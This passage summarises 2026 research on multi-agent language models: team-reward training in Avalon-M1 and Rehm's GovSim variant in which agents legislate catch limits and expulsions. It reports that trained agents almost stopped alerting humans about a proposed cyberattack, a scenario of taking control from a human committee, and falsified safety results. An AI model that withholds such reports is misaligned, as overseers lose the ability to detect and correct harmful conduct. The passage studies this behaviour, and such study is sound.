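Training can also reduce the conflict of interest that makes policing necessary. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to work in teams of up to nine agents. Every agent learned from the team's total result, with no estimate of individual contributions. The researchers then tested the model at different stages of training in social dilemmas it had not been trained on.

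In a shared fishery with a stated quota, agents asked for between 1.00 and 1.06 times the quota at every stage. The stock never collapsed, and no agent reported another to the authority available for that purpose. The agents may have had little reason to report anyone, because their requests stayed close to the limit. The result is evidence of restraint, but it doesn't show whether they would have reported serious overfishing.

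Other tests suggest they might not have. In one scenario, other agents pressed the team to join a cyberattack. No team joined, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the people in charge fell from 77% early in training to at most 3% from step 150 onwards. Until step 180, agents still considered alerting them in at least 97% of runs. Reports to humans also fell sharply in a scenario about taking control from a human committee. In a third scenario, about falsified safety results, reports to humans fell but later recovered.

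Zarov and colleagues suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for contacting anyone outside the team, but they did not test this explanation. Agents can evidently learn to refuse to take part in an offence without learning to report it.

The agents shared a training reward but still needed enforcement to cooperate reliably. In a public goods game with a punishment stage, they contributed 94–97% of their tokens throughout training. Without punishment, contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and recovered to only about half.

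### Enforcement rules written by the agents

Agents may also avoid the need for individual enforcers by writing rules that a computer carries out. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, built a version of GovSim in which five agents propose laws as short programs. The software tests each proposal, the agents vote, and any law that wins a majority takes effect in every later round. Laws can limit catches, fine agents, redistribute savings or expel members. (In another 2026 variant, agents elect a leader who guides discussion but cannot bind anyone's catch.)

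After each catch, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity. Each of the five agents needs 7 units of fish per round, so the group needs 35. With a capacity of 100, the lake can supply 50 per round indefinitely. In the harshest version, capacity falls to 56 and the lake can supply only 28, which is enough for four agents.

Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each. A run counted as a success if it lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had expelled members. When fish were plentiful, the ability to make laws raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests ($p = 0.211$). In the harshest version, the rate rose only from 0% to 2.5%.

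Once a law passes, no agent has to detect an offence or give up reward to punish it. This largely avoids second-order free-riding, but a majority still has to adopt the law. Agents passed about 35% of proposed catch limits, compared with 1.6% of proposals whose preview named a member to expel.

Support for an expulsion law depended heavily on when the expulsion would happen. Rehm took one law from an earlier game and varied the timing. Only 8.3% of votes supported it when the preview showed a named agent losing its place immediately, but 54.7% did when the expulsion would come later and the preview named nobody. Two thirds of voters mentioned the expulsion when explaining their votes on the delayed version, so most understood what the law would do. Agents may therefore find it easier to agree on penalties before they know who will face them.

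In the harshest fishery, extended reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%. It made agents propose and pass more expulsions, and all 11 successful groups reduced their membership. This differs from the free-riding that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found, but it does not show that reasoning makes agents fish with more restraint.

Expelling an agent in this game can save the other members even if that agent has broken no rule, but voters' support still depended partly on whether the agent had done anything wrong. In a separate test, Rehm told voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning, none of which the proposed law provided. Support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. It fell by only 10 points when voters were told instead that the expelled agent would die.
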